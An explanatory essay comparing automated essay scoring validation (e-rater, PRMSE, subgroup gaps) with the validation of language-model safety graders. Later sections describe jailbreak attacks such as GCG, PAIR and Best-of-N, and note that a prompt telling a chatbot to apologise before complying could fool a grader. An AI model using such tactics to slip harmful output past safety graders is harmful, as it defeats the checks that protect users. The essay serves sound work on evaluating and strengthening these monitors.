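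They therefore offered other evidence. Almost 2,000 students had each written two essays on different topics, so Attali and Burstein could compare e-rater's score on one essay with the human score on the other. Both scores contain random error, which lowers the correlation between them. The standard correction is

r′ = r / √(r₁ × r₂),

where r is the observed correlation and r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, here measured by how well a student's score on one essay predicts the same kind of score on the other. The reliability was 0.59 for e-rater and 0.58 for the average of two raters. The corrected correlation was 0.97, which implies an observed one of about 0.57. Attali and Burstein concluded that e-rater and the raters were measuring virtually the same construct.

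This is better evidence than agreement on single essays, because it shows that e-rater's scores reflect something lasting about the student. But what lasts could still be a proxy, such as essay length. A student who writes long essays one month will often write long essays the next, and Page had found a correlation of 0.55 between the lengths of two essays by the same student. The correction removes random error but not a steady habit like this. Attali and Burstein also cite an older study in which a multiple-choice test of written English, which didn't require students to write a sentence, had a corrected correlation of 0.90 with actual writing. Two tests can therefore rank the same students in nearly the same order even when students do quite different things on each.

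Ben-Simon and Bennett argue that how a computer produces its scores matters even if they are comparable to human ones, partly because features chosen to predict one group of raters' scores may make little sense to writing teachers in general. Someone who only wants to reproduce last year's scores on last year's kind of essay could reasonably disagree. The dispute is over how much anyone can infer about other kinds of essay.

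### Apologies as a stand-in for safety

In safety grading, the apology that often opens a refusal might play the role that length plays in essay grading. Even an imperfect link between apologies and safety can make a poor grader look good. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asks readers to imagine a test set in which 80% of the safe answers contain an apology.

We also suppose that 5% of the unsafe answers contain an apology. A grader that labels an answer safe if it contains an apology, and unsafe otherwise, would then correctly label 80% of the safe answers and 95% of the unsafe ones. On a balanced set, that gives an accuracy of 87.5% and a kappa of 0.75. The table applies the same grader to two other balanced sets. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

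| Test set | Safe answers with an apology | Unsafe answers with an apology | False negative rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 87.5% |
| Harmful answers usually apologise first | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Refusals rarely apologise | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 50% |

When apologies are equally common in safe and unsafe answers, the grader does no better than a coin toss. Its errors can go in either direction. In the second row it passes most of the harmful answers, which could happen if an attacker told the chatbot to apologise before complying. In the third row it flags nearly every safe answer, which could happen if a developer trained a new model to refuse more plainly. Neither change is related to harm, and the 87.5% from the original set doesn't predict either failure.

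No serious developer would release this grader, but a real grader could still rely partly on apologies along with many better signs of harm. It would then agree with people more often, and the fault would be harder to notice. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that most of the 11 language models they tested favoured apologetic answers, and that the models that agreed best with people weren't necessarily the hardest to mislead.

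Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) use measurement theory to make this objection in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. Early studies of language models as judges relied mostly on convergent validity, which means that a new measurement correlates with an established measurement of the same thing. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that a measurement needs seven kinds of evidence, including discriminant validity, which means that the scores don't also pick up things other than the intended quality. They think safety graders do badly on discriminant validity because an added apology can change a verdict, and they conclude that these graders rely on "loosely correlated proxies" such as whether the model refused.

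They also doubt that a grader's written explanation solves the problem. Asking a model to explain its verdict can improve its agreement with people, but the studies they reviewed didn't check whether the explanation described what had determined the verdict. A plausible explanation gives a grader face validity, meaning its results look reasonable. This caution applies to graders that reason through a written policy, though the reasoning may still help them apply the policy.

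*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* is a position paper with no new experiments, and its conclusion about safety rests on a few studies of older models. Those studies show that irrelevant features influenced the graders' verdicts, but not that those features alone determined them, so "rely partly on proxies" would be easier to defend than "score only proxies".

### Deane's defence of e-rater

Paul Deane of ETS gave the best-known reply on behalf of essay scoring. In Perelman's summary, *On the Relation Between Automated Essay Scoring and Modern Views* (Deane, 2013) argues that e-rater measures vocabulary, accuracy and fluency, which are real parts of writing ability and worth measuring in themselves. It also argues that fluency indicates that a student is in a position to do the harder parts of writing well, because a student who can produce correct sentences quickly has more attention left for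 the argument and the reader.

Perelman objects that much of the evidence for Deane's claim that fluency frees attention for argument came from elementary and middle school children who had 12 or 15 minutes to write. Many of the later studies concerned the mental effort of spelling and handwriting, which matters less to adults who type and use spellcheckers. He adds that because the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for graduate-school applicants, allows 30 minutes for each essay, rewarding length makes it partly a typing test. The objection weakens Deane's claim about attention but not his simpler claim that vocabulary and correctness are part of good writing.

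*Automated Essay Scoring and the Search for Valid Writing Assessment*, by Klobucar, Deane and colleagues, reports a 2010 study of first-year students at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The students wrote two timed essays for Criterion, the ETS teaching program that uses e-rater. Some also wrote an essay over 48 hours, which a member of staff graded. At the end of the semester, staff graded portfolios of coursework from a random sample of students. The e-rater scores correlated at 0.39 with the portfolio scores, and the 48-hour essay scores correlated at 0.43. These figures are based on only 116 and 56 students respectively, so the difference means little. E-rater's score on two short essays therefore predicted the quality of a semester's writing about as well as one person's score on a longer essay.

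Neither was very informative, though. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in portfolio scores. Klobucar and colleagues say that Criterion measures only some of what the course taught, and that those skills may be necessary for success but aren't sufficient. The university also used low e-rater scores to identify students who might need tutoring. Of the 93 students with low scores, only 12 ended up with a D or an F. Klobucar and colleagues see this as a sign that the early warning was valuable, but there was no comparison group, so many of these students might have done well without it.

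Deane defends e-rater by claiming less for it. If e-rater measures fluency and correctness, its score can be valid as a measure of those two qualities, even though calling it a score for "writing ability" would overstate what it measures. A developer could likewise defend the apology detector as a rough measure of how often a chatbot refuses. That would be reasonable to measure, but it wouldn't show whether an answer was harmful.

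### Whether language models escape the objection

A stronger reply for safety grading is that language models process far more of what a text conveys than e-rater could. Perelman wrote in his essay on construct validity that automated scoring would remain "reductive counting" until machines understood meaning. Whatever "understand" should mean here, language models use word order, follow references from one sentence to another, and can often tell instructions for making a poison from a warning about it, even if the two share most of their words. A program that counts rare words can't make that distinction, however well ETS chooses its weights.

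This answers one part of the sceptics' argument. Page used proxies because the computer had no access to the quality itself, and that is much less true now. The other part still holds, because a developer who trains a grader to match human labels rewards anything in the text that predicts those labels. A model that can represent both the harm in an answer and the apology at the start of it can use either or both, and the training data may do little to favour the harm. A developer can avoid training on one set of safety labels by writing instructions for a general-purpose model instead, but that model's earlier training probably included many apologetic refusals.

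A language model's proxies are harder to find than e-rater's. Anyone can read e-rater's ten features, notice that two of them multiply to give the word count, and predict where the program will go wrong. Nobody chose the language model's proxies or wrote them down, and they are spread across billions of numerical weights, so researchers usually have to find them by experiment.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an experiment that could help settle the question. It argues that a valid grader must meet two conditions. Its verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant meaning unchanged, and it should change when an edit alters that meaning enough to change the correct verdict. A grader that always answers "safe" would meet the first condition perfectly but would never meet the second. Researchers had often tested the first condition,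 but Chen and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had tested both together.

Chen and colleagues tested whether seven language models could tell when a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. One kind of edit turned a claim that a method may work in one river basin into a claim that it works in all basins. Another removed a "may" or added a "substantially". Control edits changed only the formatting, the tone or the order of the clauses. Three people labelled the edited pairs without knowing which version was the original, and Chen and colleagues kept only pairs where the majority agreed that the edit had its intended effect. They set each model's threshold so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the control edits.

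On average, the models kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the control edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on the largest share of those edits, 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout on the smallest, 9.3%. The models changed their verdicts more often when an edit made a claim cover more cases than when it made the claim more confident. So a model that can process meaning may not use the relevant part of it when giving a verdict.

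The results may not carry over to safety, because the difference between a working recipe for a nerve agent and a refusal is much larger than the subtle change made by removing a "may". Most of the seven models were also small or inexpensive, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. But the method would be easy to apply to safety. A researcher could take a harmful answer and replace the crucial steps with harmless ones, keeping the length, tone and format the same. People would confirm that the new answer was safe, and the grader's verdict should change. In a second set of pairs, the researcher would add or remove an apology without changing the instructions, and the verdict should stay the same. The first set is especially useful because the researcher doesn't have to guess which proxy the grader might be using.

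Chen and colleagues also suggest checking the test set itself. They trained simple programs to predict which of two answers was labeled better, using only surface features such as length and punctuation. On four public collections, these programs were right 55% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for human votes in MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues used that collection when they reported that GPT-4 matched people more than 80% of the time. People may sometimes have good reasons to prefer answers with those features. Even so, it is fairer to compare GPT-4 with a program that gets about 67% from surface features than with a coin toss, and GPT-4's lead over that program is much smaller.

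Chen and colleagues use "validation power" to mean the agreement a person could reach on a test set minus the agreement a surface-only program reaches. In the apology example, a second rater might agree with the labels 90% of the time. The apology detector already agrees 87.5% of the time, which would leave a better grader only 2.5 percentage points to show that it recognises harm. A set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers, and apologies in half of each, would reduce the detector's agreement to 50% and leave 40 points. High agreement on this set would be good evidence that a grader wasn't relying on apologies, though it could still be relying on something else.

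## Why test developers trust a grader only for a stated use

A grader that relies partly on apologies may still be good enough to compare two versions of a chatbot that apologise equally often, but it could be useless for deciding whether a new chatbot with different habits is safe to release. Many test developers therefore try to justify one use of a grader's scores at a time instead of calling the grader trustworthy in general, and they expect new evidence when the use changes. For example, *Evaluations of Automated Scoring Systems in Practice* (Rotou and Rupp, 2020) describes how to decide whether a scoring program is ready to deploy, given its specific purpose, the design of the test and the quality of the human scores.

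### Five kinds of evidence

In 2012, *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, by the ETS researchers Williamson, Xi and Breyer, named five kinds of evidence for relying on a program's scores. What the program can score has to fit the purpose of the test. Its scores should agree with human scores and be related to independent measures of the same ability, such as coursework grades. They should also be consistent across different questions and versions of the test. Finally, developers should examine the consequences for test takers, including subgroups such as students writing in a second language.

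The framework is best known for its numerical limits on agreement. *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* (Liu, Brew and colleagues, 2014) lists them as follows.

| Statistic | Limit | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa between program and people | At least 0.70 | Scores that are largely noise |
| Drop from rater–rater agreement to program–rater agreement | At most 0.10 | A program clearly worse than a second rater |
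| Standardised mean difference | At most 0.15 | A program that is consistently harsh or lenient |

The threshold is 0.70 because a correlation of that size accounts for about half of the variation in scores (0.70² = 0.49). The limit on the drop in agreement matters when essays are easy to score. If two raters agree at 0.90, a program that agrees with a rater at 0.75 is much worse than a second rater, even though it is above 0.70.

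The standardised mean difference is the gap between the program's average score and the raters' average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the limit is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.8 marks, the program may be at most 0.12 marks too harsh or too lenient on average. A program can meet that limit overall while being too harsh on one group and too lenient on another. According to ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), developers commonly set a limit of 0.10 or 0.15 for each subgroup as well.

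Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for programs that score alongside people on high-stakes tests. Liu and colleagues scored four low-stakes science questions, so they chose a looser scale on which a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 counts as "good". They called the choice of threshold "rather arbitrary". They concluded that even by this looser standard, their program could not yet replace human raters.

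The 0.70 limit is also poorly suited to safety grading because kappa depends on how common unsafe outputs are. A grader could meet the limit on a balanced test set and miss it on real traffic with the same error rates.

### Setting the limit by the use

The median program would fail the 0.70 limit on set 8 of the Hewlett competition, but it isn't obvious that it should, since its kappa was higher than the raters' kappa with each other. Each rater's score contains random error, so a program could predict the average score of many raters very well and still match any one of them poorly.

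ETS researchers have proposed an alternative to weighted kappa that deals with this problem, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It compares the program with a response's "true score", meaning the average score that the response would get from a very large number of raters. Nobody can observe the true score. But if two people rate some of the responses, their disagreements show how much random error one rater's score contains, and the formula subtracts it:

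PRMSE = 1 − (D − σ²) / V.

Here D is the average squared difference between the program's score and one rater's, σ² is the variance of one rater's random error, and V is the variance of the true scores. A value of 1 means the program predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every response the average score.

Suppose human scores have a variance of 1 and D is 0.52. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.60, V is 0.60 and σ² is 0.40, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.12/0.60, or 0.80. If the raters correlate at 0.80, the same D gives a PRMSE of 1 − 0.32/0.80, or 0.60. PRMSE is higher in the first case because more of the program's mismatch with a rater comes from the rater's own error.

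In *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) tested how much a low PRMSE matters. They took one question from an English test for schoolchildren, which asked students to describe a picture, and added increasing random noise to the program's scores until PRMSE fell from 0.99 to 0.46. On the full test of 32 questions, 96.8% of the 11,532 students still got the same proficiency level as with human scoring. On a shortened test of 16 questions, only 90.0% did, so the same bad scores misplaced about three times as many students.

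PRMSE also has a practical drawback, since developers need a sample of responses with at least two human ratings each to estimate it. Casabianca and colleagues mention a question with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and a PRMSE of only 0.25. Both figures could hardly come from one large set of responses, so the sample of double-rated responses may have been small or unusual.

ETS now says there is no "one-size-fits-all" threshold. It treats a program with a PRMSE above 0.95 as largely interchangeable with human raters, and a PRMSE below 0.70 as very limited evidence for the scores. For values in between, it advises developers to consider how much their case depends on agreement with people, how the program's score contributes to the final result, and how much harm a distorted score could do.

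In two of ETS's worked examples, the limit depends on more than the stakes. For a high-stakes writing test with only two tasks, ETS suggests a limit of just 0.75. A person's score made up half the result for each task, and researchers had studied the program's features extensively. For a low-stakes test with many questions, the limit was higher, at 0.80 on a closely related statistic. A complex model scored that test's written answers without a human rater, using word patterns with little obvious connection to the skill being tested. ETS says a limit of 0.90 or even 0.95 might have been justified if that test had been short and high-stakes.

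Language-model graders are more like the complex model than like e-rater. By ETS's reasoning, they must agree with people more closely than a transparent program must, because there is less other evidence that they measure the right thing. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) have since proposed practices for collecting validity evidence when generative AI does the scoring.

### How testing organisations divide the work

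Testing organisations also manage the risk by limiting what the program decides. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) discusses using e-rater as a "check score" for essays in the GRE admissions test. A person scores the essay, and ETS compares that score with e-rater's. If the gap is too large, another person can read the essay, but e-rater's score doesn't count towards the result. ETS still wants strong agreement between e-rater and human scores, since a poor check would miss human mistakes and waste money on rereading essays that already had the right score. ETS also uses advisories, which are automatic warnings about unusual essays.

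In the high-stakes writing test from ETS's examples, the result was normally the average of one human score and one automated score. If the two scores differed by more than one point, a second person scored the essay and ETS averaged all three scores, because its analysis suggested that this was more accurate than discarding the outlier.

Texas relies more on its program and sends people the answers the program scores least reliably. The program estimates how likely each of its scores is to match an expert's, and answers below the tenth percentile on that estimate go to a human rater. Answers with unusual wording or score patterns go to expert raters. Essays of fewer than nine words automatically get a zero, and no person sees them unless they fall into the random check. The Texas Education Agency aimed to send about a quarter of the answers to people but sent slightly more, partly because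 the original and retrained models each picked out answers for human scoring.

The program scored the low-confidence answers poorly, which suggests that its confidence estimates were useful. However, those estimates can't reveal answers that the program scores wrongly with high confidence. The agency can use the random check to estimate how common such mistakes are, but people correct only the ones in the sample.

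Australia's curriculum authority, ACARA, hoped to automate the marking of about 900,000 writing scripts in NAPLAN, the national school test. In *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz tested a commercial program on more than 11,000 essays from 12 writing tasks, each marked on 10 criteria. They judged the program to be as consistent as experienced markers on 11 of the 12 tasks. The exception was a story-writing task that the human markers had also found difficult.

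But the study's evidence had gaps. Lazendic and colleagues applied Williamson's limits on the drop in agreement and the mean difference, but not the minimum kappa of 0.70. They also had too few essays to compare the program's performance across groups of students, and recommended another study to do so.

ACARA planned to have both a person and the program mark every online script in 2018. Perelman objected even to this. The Armidale Express' *Marking NAPLAN with robots danger to learning* quotes him as saying it would be "extremely foolish" before critical studies were complete. Education ministers had supported the plan in principle in September 2017 but rejected it that December. According to iTnews' *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans*, ACARA said the decision was meant to "allay" concerns and maintained that automated scoring could be viable. The Educator's *NAPLAN ‘robot-marking’ plan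 scrapped* reported that the ministers left room to reconsider after further research.

Perelman was right that the evidence didn't yet justify replacing markers. But double marking could have supplied much of the missing evidence at fairly low risk, since people would have marked every script anyway. People still mark the scripts, and VCAA's *Writing marker information* invites applications to mark about 300,000 of them for the 2027 test.

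New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, has used a scoring program since 2025, starting with its literacy writing test, alongside human marking and quality checks (*AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*). In February, the national council for educational research independently reviewed the program for that test and treated whether it could be used for other assessments as a separate question (NZCER, 2026). By August, NZCER had repeated the check on newer rounds of the test.

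### What three safety uses would require

Developers could ask for the same five kinds of evidence about safety graders, but the details would depend on how they use the verdicts. The table lists what each kind might involve.

| Evidence | Ranking models | Filtering live outputs | Clearing a model for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to purpose | One policy for every model | A policy that matches what the product should block | A policy that covers the harms at issue in the decision |
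| Agreement with people | On outputs from each model | On real traffic, where unsafe outputs are rare | On outputs from the model awaiting release |
| Independent measures | Expert red-teamers rank the models similarly | User reports and appeals | Specialists test whether the instructions work |
| Generalisation | Models with new writing styles | New topics and languages | New kinds of attack |
| Consequences for groups | Similar error rates for all models | Similar error rates for all groups of users | Acceptable error rates for each type of harm |

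When a grader ranks models, differences in its error rates between models do the most harm, and errors that affect every model equally do little. Suppose that 4% of model A's outputs and 6% of model B's are unsafe. A grader with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 8.4% of A's outputs and 10.1% of B's. Both figures are much too high, but the order is right. If A's writing style raises the false positive rate on its outputs to 8%, the grader flags 11.3% of them, and A wrongly looks less safe than B.

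In a live filter, false negatives matter most when the harm is severe, as with biological weapons. For mild harms, false positives may matter more, since the filter could block many useful replies to prevent little damage. False negatives are hard to find. If 1,000 of a million replies are unsafe, the same grader passes 100 of them along with about 949,000 safe ones. Someone who read 10,000 of the passed replies at random would find about one unsafe reply. Texas's method of sending uncertain cases to people is hard to copy in a live filter because users won't wait for a human reviewer, but a slower, stronger grader could review those cases instead.

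For a release decision, false negatives matter most because they make the model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer will release a model only if less than 1% of its outputs are unsafe in testing. If the true rate was 1.6%, a grader that missed half the unsafe outputs and had no false positives would flag only 0.8%. ShieldGemma missed that share in Eiras and colleagues' comparison. False positives are easier to deal with because people can read the flagged outputs before deciding, but they rarely read the thousands that the grader passed. The developer should also choose an acceptable error rate for the grader before seeing the results. ETS gives testing companies and their clients the same advice, so that nobody picks a limit because the scoring program happens to meet it.

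### Too expensive or too lenient

Developers could reasonably object that collecting this evidence takes too much work. They often change a grader's model or prompt, and each change may require new evidence. To be 95% confident that a grader misses no more than 1% of unsafe outputs, a developer has to test it on about 300 unsafe outputs, and the grader has to catch every one. If one output in 50 is unsafe, raters would have to read about 15,000 outputs to find that many. Raters could read fewer by checking only outputs that another grader had flagged, but the test would then leave out unsafe outputs that both graders miss.

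The evidence required for a grader should depend on its use. An engineer comparing two drafts of a prompt can tolerate a much weaker grader, and supporting a 5% limit on its miss rate requires testing it on only about 60 unsafe outputs, with no misses. Developers can also reduce errors by correcting results statistically or using a panel of graders. But reading 15,000 outputs is a modest task for a company about to release a model to millions of people.

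Sceptics have the opposite worry, that a flawed measure can pass the thresholds. A program that considers only essay length could meet the limit on the drop in agreement. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* warns that agreement statistics can't establish the amount or type of inaccuracy in raters' scores. PRMSE doesn't remove this problem, because its "true score" is only the raters' average opinion and includes any mistake that most raters make.

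On a fair reading of Williamson and colleagues, agreement is just one of the framework's five kinds of evidence, and a program that only counts words would fail on another, fit to purpose. But agreement is easy to measure and has familiar thresholds, so developers are likely to concentrate on it. Developers may also have an interest in the outcome. The researchers who proposed the thresholds worked for the organisation that makes e-rater, and an AI company that grades its own models often chooses the grader, the test set and the acceptable error rate.

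## Does agreement hold for new writers, models and attacks?

A grader's measured agreement with people is an average over one set of texts. Anyone who relies on it for other texts assumes that the grader makes similar kinds of mistakes on them, about as often. This assumption can fail when the texts come from people with different writing habits, a new language model or a model under attack. Researchers call such a difference between the texts used to validate a grader and those it grades later a distribution shift. ETS encountered one among people who took the GRE.

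### Test takers from mainland China

GRE test takers at the time wrote an "issue" essay, which takes a position on a general claim, and an "argument" essay, which criticises reasoning supplied by the test. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared e-rater with human raters on about 3,000 essays of each type. On issue essays, e-rater's scores correlated more closely with a human rater's than two human raters' scores did with each other. This was true for men, women and every US ethnic group in the study.

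Human raters and e-rater also gave most groups nearly identical average scores. But on issue essays, test takers from mainland China averaged 3.74 out of 6 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters. On argument essays, African Americans averaged 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarises both this study and a larger evaluation by Ramineni and colleagues, which covered more than 750,000 essays. In the larger evaluation, the gaps reached 0.60 standard deviations for test takers from mainland China and 0.18 for African Americans, above ETS's limit of 0.10 for any group.

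A correlation can't reveal this kind of error, because adding half a point to every essay from one country leaves the correlation within that country unchanged. The error can also have little effect on the overall average. In a later ETS sample, e-rater scored issue essays from China 0.45 points higher on average than human raters did. These made up about 4% of the essays, so the gap moved the overall average by less than 0.02 points.

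Bridgeman and colleagues thought the most likely cause was memorised text. Coaching schools in mainland China encouraged students to learn long passages of generic, grammatical prose. Human raters marked these passages down as off-topic, but e-rater did not detect them. Consistent with this explanation, test takers from Taiwan, who share a language with the mainland, showed no comparable gap, and the mainland gap was smaller on argument essays, where memorised passages are harder to fit in. ETS later built software to detect passages that closely match another test taker's essay.

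A follow-up study in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection points to a second cause, the way e-rater combines its features. The Chinese issue essays were longer than average and had more language errors, but they scored higher on organisation and vocabulary. After expert raters rescored the essays with the largest disagreements, the study concluded that e-rater penalised errors too little, gave length too much weight and occasionally gave content too little. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports that raters appeared to apply conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. The GRE scoring guide describes a 3 as an essay with one or more of several faults, such as frequent minor errors that can interfere with meaning. A rater who follows the guide can therefore limit a long, well-organised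 essay to a 3 because of its grammar, whereas the extra length can make up for the errors in e-rater's sum.

Ramineni and colleagues tested whether e-rater could replace one of the two human raters, and on average it could. Because of the gaps between groups, ETS used it only to check the human score, and allowed the two scores to differ by at most half a point. This removed the gaps from the reported scores, but ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one human score.

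A language model may also be harsher on some groups of writers than on others. According to The Hechinger Report, ETS researchers compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores on 13,121 essays. GPT-4o was harsher overall, with an average of 2.8 against 3.7. Its average was about 1.1 points below the human average for Asian American students and about 0.9 points below it for white, Black and Hispanic students. Part of the extra deduction may come from GPT-4o using a narrower range of scores, which would lower any high-scoring group's average more. The Asian American students were such a group, with an average of 4.3 from human graders.

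### Essays by language models

E-rater's developers built it using essays by people, so essays by language models are a much bigger change than essays from another country. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024), ten models wrote 200 essays each, split evenly between two GRE issue questions. E-rater and professional GRE raters scored the essays on the usual scale from 0 to 6. The human raters didn't know that machines had written any of them.

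| Model | Raters' average | E-rater's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.85 | 4.53 | 0.68 |
| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 | 0.66 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

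E-rater scored all ten models' essays higher than the human raters did. The gap was widest for the original Llama. Raters gave 78% of its essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave about the same share a 4 or higher. Zhong and colleagues explain that the models' essays have almost faultless language but shallow content. Every model did at least twice as well as the human test takers on e-rater's measure of errors in punctuation and capitalisation. Polished language is therefore a poor proxy for reasoning in these essays.

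Yet e-rater put the ten models in almost the same order as the raters did, with only the top two swapped. Its scores on these essays were therefore adequate for comparing the models with each other, but they would have badly misled anyone comparing the models with human applicants. The study used only two questions, and the models are old.

Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, argues that these results don't make e-rater flawed, because generative AI has changed the assumptions behind it. That argument is reasonable for a supervised exam, where ETS can keep AI tools out. Hao also recommends screening out machine-written essays before scoring when the rules forbid AI. Safety graders can't exclude machine-written text, because nearly everything they grade comes from a language model, and each new model writes somewhat differently.

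### An audit of four safety graders

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit of safety graders on outputs from models under attack. The researchers picked 100 of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests at random and tried them on four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They used five methods of attack:

- Direct prompting sends the harmful request unchanged, several times over.
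- GCG adds a string of tokens to the request and keeps adjusting it to make the model more likely to start its reply by agreeing.
- GCG-REINFORCE does the same, but uses a grader's verdicts to guide the search.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly.
- Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters in the request, collects up to 10,000 replies and keeps the one that a grader considers most harmful.

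People labelled 6,642 of the resulting outputs on a scale from 1 (an outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves, and outside labellers who had passed a ten-item quiz labelled the rest. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

People judged 1,437 outputs harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless (78%), according to the paper's counts. The paper reverses these percentages and calls the set relatively balanced. The counts are probably right, since the paper also says that labels became less common from 1 to 5.

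The researchers tested the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge on 2,746 of these outputs. Each pairing of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, so guessing would be right half the time. The graders' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption. The HarmBench classifier had agreed with people on 93.2% of outputs in its developers' own test. Here its accuracy ranged from 45% on outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, prompted directly, to 58% on outputs from Gemma 27B, prompted the same way.

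Accuracy also varied by type of harm and by request. The graders averaged only 70% accuracy even on the 41 requests they handled best, and that figure is inflated because the researchers chose those requests based on the results.

A badly set threshold can make a good grader look poor, so the researchers also calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on the threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect grader gets 1 and a guessing one gets 0.5. On the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC was between 0.48 (for GCG-REINFORCE) and 0.64 (for GCG), so no threshold would have made it reliable on these outputs.

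### How repeated sampling collects false positives

Researchers often count an attack as successful on a request if the grader flags *any* of the replies, so an attack that collects more replies gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an attack never gets a harmful reply from a model, and the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. With one reply per request, the reported success rate would be about 1%. With 100 replies per request, it would be about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

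| False positive rate | 1 reply | 10 replies | 100 replies | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

Best-of-N can collect 10,000 replies to a request, so even a grader that wrongly flags only one harmless reply in 10,000 would give a useless attack a 63% success rate. The calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent. Replies to the same request are often similar, so a grader that correctly judges one refusal harmless will probably do the same for the next, and the real chance of at least one false flag is likely to be lower. However, Best-of-N's random changes to the request may produce more varied replies, and picking the highest-scoring reply favours the grader's mistakes.

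*A Coin Flip for Safety* estimates corrected attack success rates by multiplying each reported rate by the grader's precision for that attack, which is the share of its flags that are correct. This can change which attack ranks higher. The paper shows its corrections only as charts, so the numbers in this example are invented. An attack with a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 30% falls to 27%, below an attack with a reported rate of 60% and a precision of 70%, which falls to 42%. In the paper's leading example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

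This correction is crude. It can only lower a success rate, because it doesn't count harmful replies that the grader missed. It can also lower the rate too far when an attack produces several flagged replies to one request. If each flag independently has a 22% chance of being correct, ten flags give a 92% chance that at least one reply is harmful. The researchers make a similar calculation and recommend collecting several flagged replies per request before declaring success.

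Repeated sampling is still a legitimate way to test a model, since real attackers can also ask thousands of times. In a benchmark of 100 requests, a person could check for false flags by reading the highest-scoring reply to each request, and the next-highest if the first is harmless.

### What a screened sample can show

The "coin flip" in the paper's title applies only to a hard subset of outputs. Before labelling, the researchers ran every output through another grader, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, and kept only those it scored as harmful. This was reasonable, because most attempts end in an obvious refusal and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. But removing the easy cases makes every grader look worse than it would on the full set.

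Suppose a grader judges 10,000 outputs, of which 9,300 are plain refusals, 500 are harmless but sound harmful, and 200 are harmful. It gets all the refusals right, half of the harmless outputs that sound harmful, and 60% of the harmful ones. That is 9,670 correct judgments, or 97%. If a researcher removes the refusals and balances the rest so that half are harmful, the same grader is right on 55%. Both figures are correct, so a developer could honestly publish 97% and a critic 55%.

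In this example, the grader flags 370 outputs from the full set, including refusals, and only 120 of those flags (32%) are correct. So the argument that false positives inflate attack success rates can still hold despite the screening, even though "near-random" is a misleading general description of the graders. The best direct evidence for this argument is that people judged 78% of StrongREJECT's labelled flags to be harmless. The share for all its flags might differ, because some attacks and requests supplied far more of the labelled outputs than others.

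Because of the screening, the paper provides little evidence about false negatives. If StrongREJECT judged a harmful output safe, no person saw it. The paper can therefore measure the other four graders' miss rates only on harmful outputs that StrongREJECT caught, which may be easier or harder to judge than the rest. Separately, Eiras and colleagues found that changing only the style of the outputs could raise a grader's false negative rate by as much as 0.24.

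The screening may also partly explain why human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks went on. The researchers take the flat ratings as evidence that these attacks overcome a model's refusals without making its answers more harmful. But they acknowledge that the screen probably removed refusals from the early stages, which would have raised the early ratings.

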